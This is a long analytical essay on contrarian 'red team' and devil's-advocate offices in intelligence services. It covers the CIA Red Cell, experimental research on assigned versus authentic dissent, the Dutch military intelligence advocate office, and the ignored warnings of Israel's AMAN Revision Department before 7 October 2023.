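The Los Angeles Times' *'Secret' CIA memo on WikiLeaks is not very revelatory* (2010) compared the leaked paper on terrorism to "the musings of a Washington think tank" and summed up its conclusion: being seen as an exporter of terrorism would not be a good thing. It also pointed out that the United States harboured people whom other states regarded as enemies, such as the Uighur businesswoman Rebiya Kadeer, and that the paper had not considered what Washington would do if China came after her. The Register's *Wikileaks publishes secret CIA memo* (2010) quoted the agency's answer that such papers were meant "to simply provoke thought and present different points of view".

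Readers outside the government did not always accept that distinction. Peace News, a British campaigning paper, reported that the CIA had "privately recommended" the communication programme in the Afghan memo, and WikiLeaks described the memo as a recipe for manipulating public opinion in two allied countries. They had a point, because the memo gives advice and includes a media plan, which makes the label saying it is only meant to stimulate thought much less convincing.

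Some senior analysts in the government resented non-experts who questioned their work, while others later admitted that they had envied the unit's freedom. Zenko said at the launch of his book that the Red Cell had "tremendous appeal and traction in the intelligence community". He had unusual access to red teams, but relied heavily on people who were proud of theirs. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Think Like the Enemy, Urges Zenko in New Book on Red Teams* (2015) records that Miscik endorsed the book. "Traction" could also mean that officials enjoyed the papers and shared them. The public praise includes no example of a decision that a Red Cell paper changed.

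Richard Haass, the Council's president, who had been in the State Department when the unit began, expressed his doubts at the same event. He suggested that once a group calls itself a red team, people can dismiss its members as gadflies whose job is to challenge conventional wisdom. Zenko largely agreed. He said that officials come to expect the Red Cell to think differently and grow inured to it, which he called "a real challenge".

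His remedy is support from the boss, who must want the criticism, provide money and access, and be willing to act on bad news. He told the Council on Foreign Relations audience about an American agency that had asked him how to red-team its work on Syria. When he described the conditions for success, the officials realised that their leadership would not accept a challenge to its assumptions.

Zenko also describes a red team of six or seven people at the Federal Aviation Administration, the US aviation regulator, who from 1995 repeatedly smuggled weapons and explosives past airport screeners. Anybody could verify the results, but the regulator still did little to make the airlines improve. This complicates the comparison between attack tests and contrarian memos, because a test's results are harder to dispute than a memo but just as easy to ignore.

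The remaining complaint is that the papers can serve politics, and the released evidence supports a modest version of it. No released document shows officials ordering a conclusion from the Red Cell. But officials who choose the question can get a supportive paper without choosing the answer. The Iraq papers accepted the case for disarmament by force and examined how Saddam might obstruct it. The Afghan paper accepted the war and examined how to keep allies in it. An official could show any of these papers to a colleague as the view of the agency's free thinkers.

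### The search for bin Laden

The best-known red team review before the May 2011 raid on bin Laden's house in Pakistan came from a group at the National Counterterrorism Center, not the Red Cell. The center brings together U.S. agencies' work on terrorism. Its director, Michael Leiter, had argued that people who had not built the case should examine it, and President Obama heard about the review days before he ordered the raid. The Red Cell may well have contributed too. In teaching notes for Zenko's book, the Council on Foreign Relations cites the Red Cell's alternative analyses before the raid as an example of successful red teaming.

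The group's members had no new evidence, so they reviewed what the CIA had and considered who else might be living in the house. Published accounts differ on the full range of their estimates, but the most sceptical member put the chance that bin Laden lived there at about 40 per cent. Some of the CIA's own analysts were above 90 per cent. Obama later said he had treated the odds as roughly even.

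Since bin Laden was there, the group's caution moved the president away from the truth. The estimate could still have been sound, because something with a 40 per cent chance should happen two times in five. The review was useful because it gave a definite probability, which Obama could weigh against the value of success and the consequences of a failed raid before deciding that 40 per cent was enough. Mudd would not have had to ask what to do with it. But the reviewers had one narrow question and a decision-maker waiting for the answer, whereas the Red Cell's job was to look for questions nobody was asking, few of which have a deadline.

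### Congress and the rest of the agencies

After the failures over the September 2001 attacks and Iraq's weapons, Congress passed the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004, which created the Director of National Intelligence. The act told the new director to make someone responsible for ensuring that agencies carry out alternative analysis, "commonly referred to as 'red-team analysis'", where appropriate. An agency could comply by having its ordinary analysts consider alternatives, and the words "as appropriate" let officials decide when to do so. The blog Red Teams quotes *Foreign Policy* as saying that every US intelligence agency had to have a red team, which overstates the requirement.

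In March 2005 the presidential commission on the Iraq intelligence failure recommended more contrarian offices that would be "licensed to be troublesome". The Defense Intelligence Agency, which serves the Pentagon, also had a devil's advocate. The Red Cell was already in its second year when the failure happened. The recommendation may still be right, but the timing suggests that a licence is not enough, and that somebody must also check whether the unit is being troublesome about the most important things.

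Directives for the whole intelligence community then made considering alternatives a standard for ordinary analysis. This standard covers far more papers than a small unit could. It also returns the job of questioning assumptions to the people who hold them, as the managers had preferred in 1974.

US Central Command, which is responsible for the Middle East, also set up a red team in April 2006, on the orders of the defence secretary, Donald Rumsfeld. Its members had to offer alternative viewpoints, question common assumptions and anticipate unintended consequences. The command later had people impersonate the Islamic State. Zenko says commanders did not find the impersonators very useful, and that their work differed little from what an Arabic speaker could learn from the news. He thinks it is easier to imagine an enemy's view than to see the blind spots of one's own organisation. Britain's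 defence intelligence staff had formed a red team a month before the Iraq war. It wrote five papers, which officials circulated widely, but the later British inquiry could not establish how anyone had used them.

The Red Cell was still working in 2021. It is not public whether it still exists in 2026, who its head reports to or what its members write about. Its past survival is only moderate evidence that it continues today, because by Henshaw's account an unsupportive director could marginalise or disband it, and the CIA would not have to announce that.

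## Evidence on assigned dissent from experiments and from Dutch military intelligence

In 1974 American intelligence managers objected that a devil's advocate is only playing a part and that everyone knows it. Psychologists and management researchers have since tested versions of that objection, mostly on students and business managers and rarely on intelligence analysts. They largely agree that someone who really disagrees helps a group more than someone assigned to disagree. It is less clear whether an assigned advocate is better than none.

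### The Vatican's advocate

The oldest devil's advocate is a poor test of the idea, although people often cite it. In the late sixteenth century Pope Sixtus V created the post, formally the Promoter of the Faith, whose holder assembled every possible argument against a candidate for beatification or canonisation, the two stages by which the Catholic Church declares someone a saint. After Pope John Paul II reformed the procedure in 1983, the post survived, but its holder no longer had to oppose each candidate, and canonisations rose steeply. In their history of AMAN's Revision Department, Sternberg and his colleagues say instead that the office closed that year, and that the Church recognised more saints in the next two decades than in the thousands of years before.

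They give no source for the count. It could be correct only for formal papal canonisations, because for roughly its first thousand years the Church mostly left the recognition of saints to local communities and bishops. A more serious problem is that John Paul II changed several things at once. His reform also reduced the number of miracles the Church normally required and gave local bishops more responsibility for investigations, and he wanted more saints from more countries. In 1984 he canonised 103 Korean martyrs together, but earlier popes had beatified all of them, so a devil's advocate of the old kind had already had a chance to object.

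A higher count also doesn't show that the Church made more mistakes, since nobody has an independent list of who deserved to be a saint. The advocate probably did slow canonisation down, as an official whose job is to object usually will. But an intelligence service wants fewer wrong assessments, not fewer assessments overall.

### Students and business cases

Experimenters can avoid some of these problems by randomly assigning similar groups to different procedures. In a typical experiment, groups of students read a business case and recommend a strategy. Under devil's advocacy, half of a group proposes a plan and the other half criticises it, without offering its own, until both halves accept a revised version. Under dialectical inquiry, the other half develops a rival plan from opposite assumptions, and the two halves debate. A consensus group talks until its members agree. Judges then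 score the recommendations and the assumptions behind them.

David Schweiger, William Sandberg and James Ragan published the best-known comparison in 1986. Groups using either form of organised conflict produced better recommendations and assumptions than consensus groups. But members of the consensus groups were happier with their groups and more willing to accept the decision.

Schweiger and Sandberg (1989), in *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision-making*, looked for an explanation by comparing each group's work with its members' individual work. Groups using either conflict method did significantly better than their members' average, and the consensus groups did not. This is a modest standard, since a group could meet it just by listening to its ablest member, but many real groups fail to do that. *Uncovering hidden profiles* describes an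 extreme case, in which each member holds a clue that the others lack and the team needs all the clues to find the best answer. Lieutenant Siman-Tov's reading of the Egyptian exercise was a clue of this kind. An advocate helps if his challenge makes the holder of the clue speak up, and probably does little if he argues only from what everyone already knows.

Researchers disagreed for years about whether devil's advocacy or dialectical inquiry was the better conflict method. Stone, Sivitanides and Magro, in *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, gave 25 groups a complicated planning task. The groups using devil's advocacy produced better assumptions than those using dialectical inquiry but took longer. Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan had found dialectical inquiry better at bringing out assumptions. *The Boundaries Extended* (1991) describes two experiments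 in which final-year business students and experienced managers played a computerised business game. Dialectical inquiry left players in a better long-term position than devil's advocacy or consensus did, and they were more satisfied with it.

Small samples may explain part of this. With 25 groups split between two methods, the usual statistical test has only about an even chance of detecting a true difference of 0.8 standard deviations, which psychologists conventionally call large. Schwenk (1989) pooled the earlier experiments to settle the dispute in *A meta-analysis on the comparative effectiveness of devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry*. His second meta-analysis, in 1990, compared each method with relying on an expert's unchallenged plan and found a clearer benefit for devil's advocacy than for dialectical inquiry. Valacich and Schwenk later summarized more than 20 years of work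 in *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects on face-to-face and computer-mediated group decision* as showing that both methods improve group performance over expert-based approaches without conflict.

These experiments are good evidence that organised criticism can improve a plan, but weaker evidence about intelligence analysts. A student has held his view of the case for perhaps an hour and will not lose standing if he drops it, whereas an analyst may have defended a view in print for years. The case contains all the information there is, and no adversary is trying to deceive the students. Judges decide which plan is good, but an intelligence assessment can be well argued and still turn out to be wrong. The groups usually meet their advocate only once, so the experiments cannot show what happens when the same office objects every month for ten years. I expect most of these differences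 make devil's advocacy look more effective in the experiments than it would be in an intelligence agency.

Schweiger and Sandberg partly answered this objection by later studying working managers. With Paula Rechner, in *Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches* (1989), they followed fast-advancing middle managers over several sessions, and dialectical inquiry and devil's advocacy again did better than consensus. The managers were used to defending plans, though these plans were not their own.

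### Pretending to disagree

The psychologist Charlan Nemeth compared assigned dissent with authentic dissent. Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes one of her experiments. Each participant considered a compensation case and learned on a first ballot that two other people shared her preference for a low award. In one version a third person, B, also agreed. In the others B wanted a high award, and participants believed either that this was B's own opinion or that the experimenter had asked B to play devil's advocate. The experimenters wrote the arguments beforehand and used identical ones for both kinds of dissenter, so any difference in response between these two versions came from what participants believed about B. Participants then listed their thoughts about the case, and the researchers counted them and separated participants' own ideas from paraphrases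 of what others had said.

The devil's advocate seemed mainly to prompt thoughts that supported the participants' original view. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, then tested whether the problem was that participants did not know what the advocate really thought. Some participants learned that he believed the position he was arguing, some learned that he did not, and others learned nothing about his opinion. This time the researchers measured the number and quality of participants' solutions, and the authentic dissenter did better than all three kinds of advocate.

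The result for the sincere advocate is the most awkward for a contrarian unit. Colonel Even believed in leaving Lebanon, but he argued for it in a formal contrary paper. If the result applies to his case, that format may have weakened his argument even with readers who knew he meant it.

In the Behavioral Scientist interview *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth says that people find it stimulating when someone truly believes something different, and that they cannot really argue with someone who is pretending. Presumably this is because no argument will change a pretender's mind. She also says that a majority's power lies in its unanimity, so a single challenger frees other people to think even when he is wrong. An assigned advocate ought to have the same effect, but his colleagues may assume that he privately agrees with them, and then the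 majority still looks unanimous.

Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey put 201 employees and managers from companies and public organisations, rather than students, into groups of three. In some groups all three members had individually preferred the same option, and in others one member had preferred a different one. Some groups of each kind also used devil's advocacy. The researchers measured whether the groups sought information that favoured the option they already preferred. Real disagreement among the members reduced this bias more than devil's advocacy did.

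This is probably the most relevant measure in any of the experiments for an intelligence service, because analysts decide what to look for as well as how to interpret it. Kashi found the reports of coastal missiles in Lebanon because he went looking for them. But the experimenters could create real disagreement by selecting people who already differed. A director whose analysts all share an assumption has to look for dissenters outside the organisation. He also has to avoid repeating what the organisers of Team B did, which was to choose outsiders for their conclusions.

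### Thinking harder or defending harder

The business experiments and Nemeth's conflict less than they seem to. Schweiger and his colleagues compared groups that had an assigned advocate with groups that had no organised challenge, while Nemeth mainly compared assigned advocates with real dissenters. An assigned advocate could easily be better than no challenge but worse than a real dissenter.

The studies do conflict over how a devil's advocate affects the majority. The business groups apparently reconsidered their plans, whereas Nemeth's participants looked for reasons to keep their opinion. One likely explanation is that the business groups had to revise the plan until the critics accepted it, while Nemeth's participants could disregard the objection. Someone who receives a contrarian memo can usually disregard it too. AMAN's 2008 rule that analysts must answer formal contrary papers puts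 readers in a position closer to that of the business groups, provided they obey it.

The way researchers measured success may also matter. A group that responds to criticism by finding better arguments for its original idea will hand in a plan with clearer assumptions and fewer gaps, and judges may well give it a higher mark. In intelligence work, that response could be harmful. The CIA analysts who wrote the bulletin of 6 October 1973 already had an innocent explanation for most of the warning signs. An advocate who prompted them to find better explanations would have made the bulletin more convincing but no more accurate.

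A better defence is still useful to the reader when the assessment is right, as most probably are. Knowing that a challenge may come could also change how analysts work from the start. Leiden Security and Global Affairs' *Devil's advocacy and cyber security* concludes from published accounts of the Israeli department that groupthink and clashing egos persist but are partly contained, because analysts have to argue their case and expect criticism. An analyst who expects criticism might check a doubtful assumption or might only prepare an answer in case somebody asks about it, and outsiders would have trouble telling which he had done.

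On this evidence, Nemeth's results are a better guide to memos that nobody has to answer, such as the CIA Red Cell's papers, while the business experiments are more relevant to procedures in which critics must be satisfied before a paper goes out.

### A language model as the advocate

Researchers have begun to give the role of devil's advocate to large language models, the systems behind AI chatbots. *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate* (Chiang, Lu, Li and Yin, 2024) reports a randomised experiment with groups that received a recommendation from a separate AI system. The experiment tested four versions of the advocate, which objected either to the AI recommendation or to the majority's opinion, and either joined in the conversation or did not. The versions that objected to the recommendation showed some promise in helping groups judge when to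 rely on it. Participants generally did not find that the advocate added much work.

The groups in that experiment had not written the recommendation, so they had less reason to defend it than people have to defend their own opinions. Analysts whose own assessment is challenged are in the position of Nemeth's participants, and a machine that argues whatever its user asks for is an extreme case of the pretender she describes. Users who tell a language model to object to everything can discount its objections as easily as any other assigned dissent, even though the model costs little to run, does not tire and has no career to protect.

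### Tests on analysts

One experiment suggests that professional analysts react differently from students. *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, a report by Artner, Girven and Bruce for the research institute RAND, describes a 2004 test by the Mitre Corporation of analysis of competing hypotheses, a method whose users list every explanation they can think of and look for evidence against each. The method reduced confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes, only among participants with no professional intelligence background. Although the method is not devil's advocacy, the result is a reason not to assume that what works on novices will work on experts.

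Other tests had equally mixed results. In 2000 the Joint Military Intelligence College published two experiments with analysts at military intelligence centres. Using a structured method to test hypotheses made the analysts much more accurate in one experiment and had little effect in the other. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting, reported in 2005 that developing scenarios made people's predictions less accurate. Defenders of scenarios reply that intelligence agencies use them to show policymakers several possible futures, not to predict which one will happen.

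Artner and his colleagues also reviewed 63 papers that US agencies produced in 2013 and 2014. Eighteen showed some use of structured techniques, most often alternative scenarios, but the reviewers listed none as using devil's advocacy. A devil's advocate might have worked on a draft without the final paper showing it. However, the reviewers thought analysts were unlikely to have used structured techniques without showing it in most of the CIA papers, because almost all of those papers described how the research was done.

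One CIA paper set Team A against Team B on a country's political future. The reviewers could not tell whether the teams really disagreed or were only following a technique, and said readers would have wanted to know. Nemeth's results suggest why the difference matters. The paper also did not list the signs that would show which team was turning out to be right.

Artner and colleagues thought that the papers using structured techniques considered a wider range of outcomes than the others. That is weak evidence of quality, since a paper built around alternative scenarios will almost inevitably consider more outcomes, and the reviewers did not check whether any of the papers proved accurate. They suggested trying devil's advocacy or competing teams on judgements the agencies hold with high confidence, where Graham had wanted his artificial dissents. They doubted that senior officials would follow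 the reasoning behind several opposed outcomes without a clear conclusion, and proposed keeping some of these papers mainly for other analysts.

Their report cautions that devil's advocacy does not necessarily make people re-examine their assumptions and sometimes increases their confidence in the view they prefer. One of the two works they cite for this is Nemeth's 2001 paper, so the report does not independently confirm her findings. Coulthart's doctoral thesis, *Improving the Analysis of Foreign Affairs* (2015), is more favourable. In a systematic review of research, he found moderate to strong evidence for devil's advocacy and concluded that conflict tends to improve analysis. His own experiment with 21 graduate students of intelligence supported two other findings of the review but not the one on devil's advocacy, which therefore rests on the earlier studies and their limitations.

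Coulthart also surveyed 80 analysts at one US agency, and a third said they never used structured techniques. Analysts trained in these techniques were more likely to use them. He found no significant link between use and time pressure, although many of the people RAND interviewed blamed lack of time for not using them. If Coulthart is right, training analysts in the techniques would do more to encourage challenge than giving them longer deadlines. But a survey of 80 people could easily miss a modest effect of deadlines.

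### The Dutch devil's advocate

Claver's *The Devil's Advocate within Dutch military intelligence* is a rare account of a contrarian office outside Israel and the United States. The Dutch Defence Intelligence and Security Service set up its Devil's Advocate in 2008 to improve quality and counter groupthink. Claver describes a small team that reports directly to the service's director and has full access to information. He holds the post himself, so he knows the office well and has an interest in its reputation.

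At first the team reviewed dozens of finished intelligence papers a year, sometimes adding scenario exercises, contrary analyses or competing hypotheses. Its members discuss each of their reports with the analysts who wrote the original paper. Claver says the aim is to test an assessment's logic and consistency without setting out to prove it wrong, and he warns that careless use leads to "contrarian fatigue" or outright resistance. In the Israeli officers' terms, the team's work is mostly peer review, with some *ipcha mistabra*.

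Claver cites the research on authentic dissent in support of his office, but he uses the term more loosely than the psychologists do. He means a real critique that follows a thorough investigation, whereas Nemeth's authentic dissenters had not been asked to criticise. The Dutch reviewers fall between her authentic dissenters and her devil's advocates. The director assigns them to examine a paper but does not tell them what to conclude, so when they object, analysts have some reason to think they mean it. Nemeth's advocates, even the sincere one, had been told which side to argue. Her results therefore count less against an office like the Dutch one than against a unit that must always take the opposite side.

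The team later moved from individual assessments to examining how much the service depended on information from foreign allies and how well its analytical methods and internal procedures worked. After budget cuts began in 2012, the service's leaders had the team design a system for linking spending to intelligence requirements, including a "quantification matrix" and regular feedback from customers. The system helped them set priorities, and some departments began to see the team's findings as management oversight instead of review by colleagues. Their suspicion was reasonable, because analysts have less reason to be frank about a paper's weak points when the reviewer also helps management allocate the budget.

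According to Claver, steady support from senior leaders protected the office, and by the mid-2010s the service had accepted it as quality assurance. Its main difficulty then was keeping access to data systems. Analysts increasingly rely on software that processes far more data than anyone can read, so the office has started to examine the data, models and algorithms as well as the written assessments.

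Claver and van de Meeberg (2021), in *Devil's Advocacy within Dutch military intelligence (2008-2020)*, ask in their subtitle whether the office is an effective instrument for quality assurance. They say it gives management valuable feedback on the service's performance and on what customers think of its work. Managers could benefit from this feedback even if the assessments were no more accurate than before. Claver writes in his own essay that the office makes intelligence more credible and decision-makers more confident in it. Greater confidence is an improvement only if the assessments are good enough to justify it, and he gives no example of an assessment that his team corrected.

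## The Israeli department's warnings before 7 October 2023 and what followed

In September 2023, AMAN's analysts assumed that Israeli deterrence was holding Hamas back and that the movement wanted quiet in the Gaza Strip, which it ruled. AMAN had created the Revision Department half a century earlier to challenge shared assumptions about an enemy. The head of the department told AMAN's leaders that September that this one was wrong. Less than three weeks later, on 7 October, Hamas attacked southern Israel, killing about 1,200 people and abducting 251.

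### Four warnings in a week

Israel's Channel 12 revealed the warnings by the department's head, and The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil’s Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn* reports them in English. On 21 September the officer, whom the channel did not name, wrote a paper disputing that Hamas wanted quiet. On 26 September he wrote a second paper and made the same case in a speech at AMAN's annual strategic assessment session. The next day he made it again at a weekly discussion in front of AMAN's director, Major General Aharon Haliva.

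His main claim was that Hamas would soon start a confrontation with Israel because it saw the strategic situation changing fundamentally. Israel and Saudi Arabia were moving towards normal relations, and the Palestinian Authority, Hamas's rival in the West Bank, was showing signs of recovery. Like Colonel Even's 1998 paper on Lebanon, the argument rested on the adversary's interests, and the published summary mentions no secret report supporting it.

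The summary comes from a letter the officer wrote on 3 December 2023, eight weeks after the attack. Channel 12 quoted the letter but not the papers, and he had an obvious reason to present his warnings in a good light. But he gave dates and meetings that many officers could check, and said the papers had gone to all the decision-makers in the military and the political leadership. The sequence is probably reliable, though hindsight may have influenced his account of what he emphasised.

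He said who would act and roughly when but, as far as the summary shows, not what Hamas would do, where, or with how many people. In May 2021 Hamas had started a confrontation by firing rockets at Jerusalem, and Israel's General Staff still regarded rockets as the main threat from Gaza. It estimated that there were about 15,000 of them, according to ynet's *'Jericho Wall'*. The worst surprise attack that Southern Command had planned for involved several dozen attackers crossing at six to eight points. A reader who accepted the department's whole warning could therefore have prepared for rockets without strengthening the border, which thousands of Hamas fighters crossed on 7 October.

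### What else the readers had

The department's papers reached readers who were receiving other assessments in the same weeks.

| Date in 2023 | Who | What they told their readers |
|---|---|---|
| 19 September | Unit 8200, AMAN's signals intelligence unit | Hamas is training for a large-scale invasion |
| 21 September | Revision Department | Hamas will soon start a confrontation |
| About 23 September | Mossad | Hamas's leaders in Gaza do not want a confrontation |
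| 26 and 27 September | Revision Department | The warning of 21 September again, in a second paper and two talks |
| End of September | Temporary "red teams" | The prevailing view of Hamas is largely right |
| Late September or early October | An NCO in Unit 8200 | Hamas has forces that can carry out its invasion plan on order |

According to Israel National News, which cited another Channel 12 report, the Mossad's paper said that Hamas's leaders in Gaza were not seeking a military confrontation "at this time" but would not shrink from one that Israel forced on them. When the paper became public, the Mossad responded by pointing to the division of responsibilities the government set in 2005. The Agranat Commission had wanted the Mossad to offer a second opinion alongside AMAN's, and on Hamas the prime minister had opinions from both agencies, which agreed.

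The military had also set up red teams a few weeks before the attack, partly to question its assumptions about mass protests at the border fence. Investigators later concluded that Hamas had used the protests as cover for placing explosives. The teams also had to re-examine the view that Israel had deterred Hamas and that Hamas wanted a long-term arrangement. At the end of September, according to ynet, they largely endorsed the intelligence view that Yahya Sinwar, Hamas's leader in Gaza, was acting pragmatically. Their further conclusions were due in November.

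AMAN, the Mossad and the red teams all disagreed with the department, which consisted of two officers whose job was to dissent. Their agreement with one another was weaker evidence than it seemed, because their opinions were not independent. The intelligence historian Uri Bar-Yosef, in *בין שני כישלונות* ("Between Two Failures"), says that Israel relied almost entirely on signals intelligence for its knowledge of Hamas and neglected agents and open sources. AMAN had disbanded its open-source unit in 2021. On 25 August 2023 a senior Hamas leader, Saleh al-Arouri, warned in an interview of a large regional war and argued for exploiting the divisions among Israelis. An Israeli research institute published an analysis of the interview, but Bar-Yosef found no response to it in the intelligence services. The interview would have given the department some of the evidence its argument lacked.

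Little is known about what happened to the department's papers after it sent them out. The accounts mention no reply and no minister who asked about them. Under AMAN's 2008 rule, analysts had to answer every formal contrary paper in writing and discuss it. The 27 September meeting may have counted as that discussion, although The Times of Israel describes it as a regular weekly meeting. No published source shows whether the papers counted as formal contrary papers.

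Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu received other warnings that year. Between March and July, AMAN sent him four letters, two of them from the head of research, saying that Israel's internal divisions were eroding its deterrence. About two and a half months before the attack, the chief of staff, Herzi Halevi, wrote to him that enemies had noticed, according to The Times of Israel's *Weeks before Oct. 7, IDF chief warned Netanyahu*. The head of the Shin Bet, the domestic security service, warned him of war by telephone. In October 2026, Netanyahu's former military secretary, Avi Gil, said on television that all the security chiefs had repeatedly warned of war. The Times of Israel's *PM’s ex-military secretary* reports Netanyahu's furious denial of Gil's account, which came 19 days before an election.

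Even if Gil is right, those warnings differed from the department's. AMAN had told the prime minister that Israel's enemies saw weakness, but Bar-Yosef quotes the military's investigation as finding that its assessment of Gaza did not change. AMAN still believed that Hamas was not preparing for a wide war. A former AMAN lieutenant colonel writes in JNS's *I was caught by surprise on Oct. 7* that the security chiefs expected trouble from Hizballah or Iran. Netanyahu could therefore have taken every general warning seriously and still reinforced the wrong border. Of the warnings to political leaders described here, only the department's named Hamas as the side that would start the fighting.

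### Sergeant "V"

The NCO in Unit 8200 had concrete evidence of what Hamas could do. The Israeli press identifies her by the first letter of her name, and English accounts often call her Sergeant "V", though they disagree about her rank. She knew about Jericho Wall, the Israeli name for Hamas's plan to overrun the Gaza Division, which guarded the border, and attack Israeli territory. AMAN had found a conceptual version in 2018 and a detailed one in May 2022. Most senior officers who discussed the plan thought it described a force that Hamas hoped to build one day.

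V argued that Hamas was practising it. In July 2023 she described a drill, watched by senior Hamas figures, in which fighters rehearsed shooting down a jet and two helicopters, then seizing a kibbutz and a military college, according to efrat.blog's *Oct. 7* (2026), a personal blog that relays ynet's reporting. Emanuel Fabian's *Lt. Col. Aryeh Amidror named as Gaza Division intel officer* describes the dossier that Unit 8200 issued on 19 September, which covered exercises in raiding towns and army posts and instructions on holding hostages, including when to kill them.

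When officers seemed not to heed the dossier, V emailed several of them, including the Gaza Division's intelligence officer. She wrote that Hamas already had forces that had practised the plan and would know what to do when the order came. She thought intelligence would probably not give enough notice to prevent the attack, and suggested that the army start planning how to deal with it. Fabian reports that the division's intelligence officer called her warnings "completely imaginary". The Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), an American research organisation, quotes a milder version, "It sounds imaginary to me", and attributes it only to a senior intelligence officer of the same rank.

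The two warnings would have supported each other. Senior officers set aside V's evidence of capability because they were confident about Hamas's intentions, and the head of the Revision Department was challenging that confidence. Anyone who thought his argument speculative could have read about Hamas's preparations in a dossier issued two days before his first paper. But nothing published shows that either knew of the other's work.

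The department's remit may explain some of this. All Israel News' *IDF implements radical changes in its intelligence branch after Oct 7 failures*, citing Israel's Army Radio, says that on 7 October the department had two officers, who could challenge only the Research Division's assessments. V worked elsewhere in AMAN, and the officer who dismissed her worked in a field division. The department's officers had the right to read raw intelligence, but two people cannot read much of what a signals unit collects. V warned that the signals unit's own staff had given about 90 per cent of the material only a preliminary listen.

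Psychologists' experiments suggest that a sincere dissenter is more persuasive than an assigned one. V was sincere and had the better evidence, yet she failed too. The participants in those experiments were equals, whereas V was writing to officers who outranked her and could decide how far her view went. Lieutenant Siman-Tov had been in the same position in 1973. Still, V's warnings had more visible effect than the department's. Her commander repeated her warning to visiting officers from Southern Command. If the blog's account is right, her pressure also led the Gaza Division to hold a discussion about a possible raid on 26 September, the day the head of the department gave his speech, though the division did not invite her.

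### The meeting to challenge assumptions

The Gaza Division's intelligence officer, Lieutenant Colonel Aryeh Amidror, gives a different account of that discussion. In March 2026 he petitioned a court to stop the military from dismissing him, and Army Radio later published the filing. According to Israel National News, Amidror said that V had found the Hamas exercise because Amidror had told Unit 8200 to look for such training. He said he then called the discussion himself "with the aim of challenging the prevailing concept" that Hamas had neither the capability nor the intention to carry out a large raid. He quoted an email in which he told V that he was trying to raise the threat assessment and expected their views to converge as more material came in.

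The officer may have wanted to do more than silence V, since that did not require commissioning the work or circulating a summary. But he did not invite her or let her present her assessment, although she knew the evidence for the other side best. The division commander did not hear of the intelligence until later. According to the blog, other analysts treated the exercises as routine training, and their view prevailed.

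The date of the meeting is uncertain. Israel National News says that Amidror acknowledges scheduling the discussion only after the holidays. A meeting on 26 September came the day after Yom Kippur but before the week-long festival of Sukkot, so the two accounts may describe the same meeting. He was more likely referring to a follow-up, because ynet mentions a discussion at which participants suggested looking at the subject again "after the holidays", the last of which fell on 7 October, the day Hamas attacked.

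Amidror also said that a summary of the discussion went as high as the chief of staff. Halevi has said that he knew nothing about Jericho Wall until late October 2023. Both statements can be true if the summary described a possible raid without mentioning the plan, or if nobody drew it to Halevi's attention. Either way, a challenge that leaves out the strongest evidence could easily have left a reader less worried than before.

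The military told the court it had found a series of professional errors in Amidror's conduct on the night before the attack and earlier. He denied any professional or command responsibility, and argued that warning of war was not the job of a division's intelligence staff. On 30 June 2026 the court ruled that the dismissal process was lawful, as Fabian reports in *Gaza Division intel officer on October 7 formally dismissed from the IDF*, and the military discharged him that September.

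### Who failed

The record gives some support to the criticism that the department failed. Its head wrote of a confrontation rather than an invasion, and the published summary does not mention the most alarming evidence AMAN had. He may also have been late. Investigators found that Hamas had come close to carrying out Jericho Wall in the spring of both 2022 and 2023, so the belief that Hamas was deterred had been wrong for at least 17 months when he wrote his first paper. It is not public whether the department had challenged that belief earlier.

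Still, the head of the department challenged the assumption that mattered most before the attack, and he was right about which way it was wrong. In 2003 Colonel Kashi had sent the navy one letter about missiles and got no answer. The department's head in 2023 wrote twice and then made his case in person, the last time to the head of AMAN. It is hard to see what else a unit without authority over anyone could have done to be heard, although he could have given his readers more to act on.

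The case against the people who received the warnings is stronger. The head of the department reported to Haliva, who heard the argument ten days before the attack. According to Bar-Yosef, Haliva had said publicly in September 2022 that the quiet in Gaza would last at least five years.

Readers had some excuse, because the warning was vague, other reviewers disagreed with it, and it came from an officer whose job was to object. The department's former officers use a nearly identical dispute as their example of an *ipcha mistabra* paper, so someone used to such exercises could have taken the September papers for another one, even if their writer meant every word. That might excuse a reader for declining to reinforce the border for an unspecified period, but not for failing to telephone Unit 8200 and ask what Hamas had been training for. On 27 September the answer was in an eight-day-old dossier.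 No published account mentions such a call by anyone who heard the department's head.

Another possible explanation is that the department did harm by existing, because its presence reassured everybody that somebody was questioning the assessments. Proving this would require a document or witness showing that an official felt safer about the assessment because the department had tested it, and none has come to light. The department was also openly disagreeing at the time, which should not have reassured anyone.

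The evidence of false reassurance concerns other things. Bar-Yosef describes a belief that, even if deterrence failed, Israel's intelligence collection would give timely warning of an attack. This belief rested largely on a set of technical projects that the press calls "the secret tool". Similarly, Sarit Shapira, who led AMAN's behavioural scientists until mid-2023, writes in *הקול הנעלם* ("The Missing Voice") that senior commanders noticed officers had become less willing to voice unpopular opinions. The commanders thought this was limited to organisational matters and assumed that everyone still spoke frankly on professional questions. The red teams and Amidror's discussion could have reassured people more directly. Each was meant to challenge the prevailing view but largely left it unchanged, and Amidror later offered his discussion to a court as proof that he had questioned that view.

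The documents therefore favour the view that the department did most of its job but its readers did not do theirs. A sharper paper would have been harder for them to dismiss. Analysts may also have left the doubting to the department, as the reassurance theory implies, but the papers published so far would show little evidence of that.

### What the inquiries say about challenge

The military's investigations deal mainly with why officers misread evidence. ynet (2026) reports newly declassified findings that at least five warning signs reached AMAN and Southern Command on the night of 6–7 October. Dozens of Israeli SIM cards, which the Shin Bet had arranged to plant with Hamas, were activated across Gaza. Haliva's predecessor called the cards a "red button" that clearly signals war when it flashes. Rocket and anti-tank units moved unusually, and Hamas's military chief, Mohammed Deif, went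 into an underground shelter. Officers found a harmless explanation for each sign, as CIA analysts had done on the eve of the 1973 war. The Revision Department took days or weeks to write its papers, so it had no role that night, and its chance had come in September.

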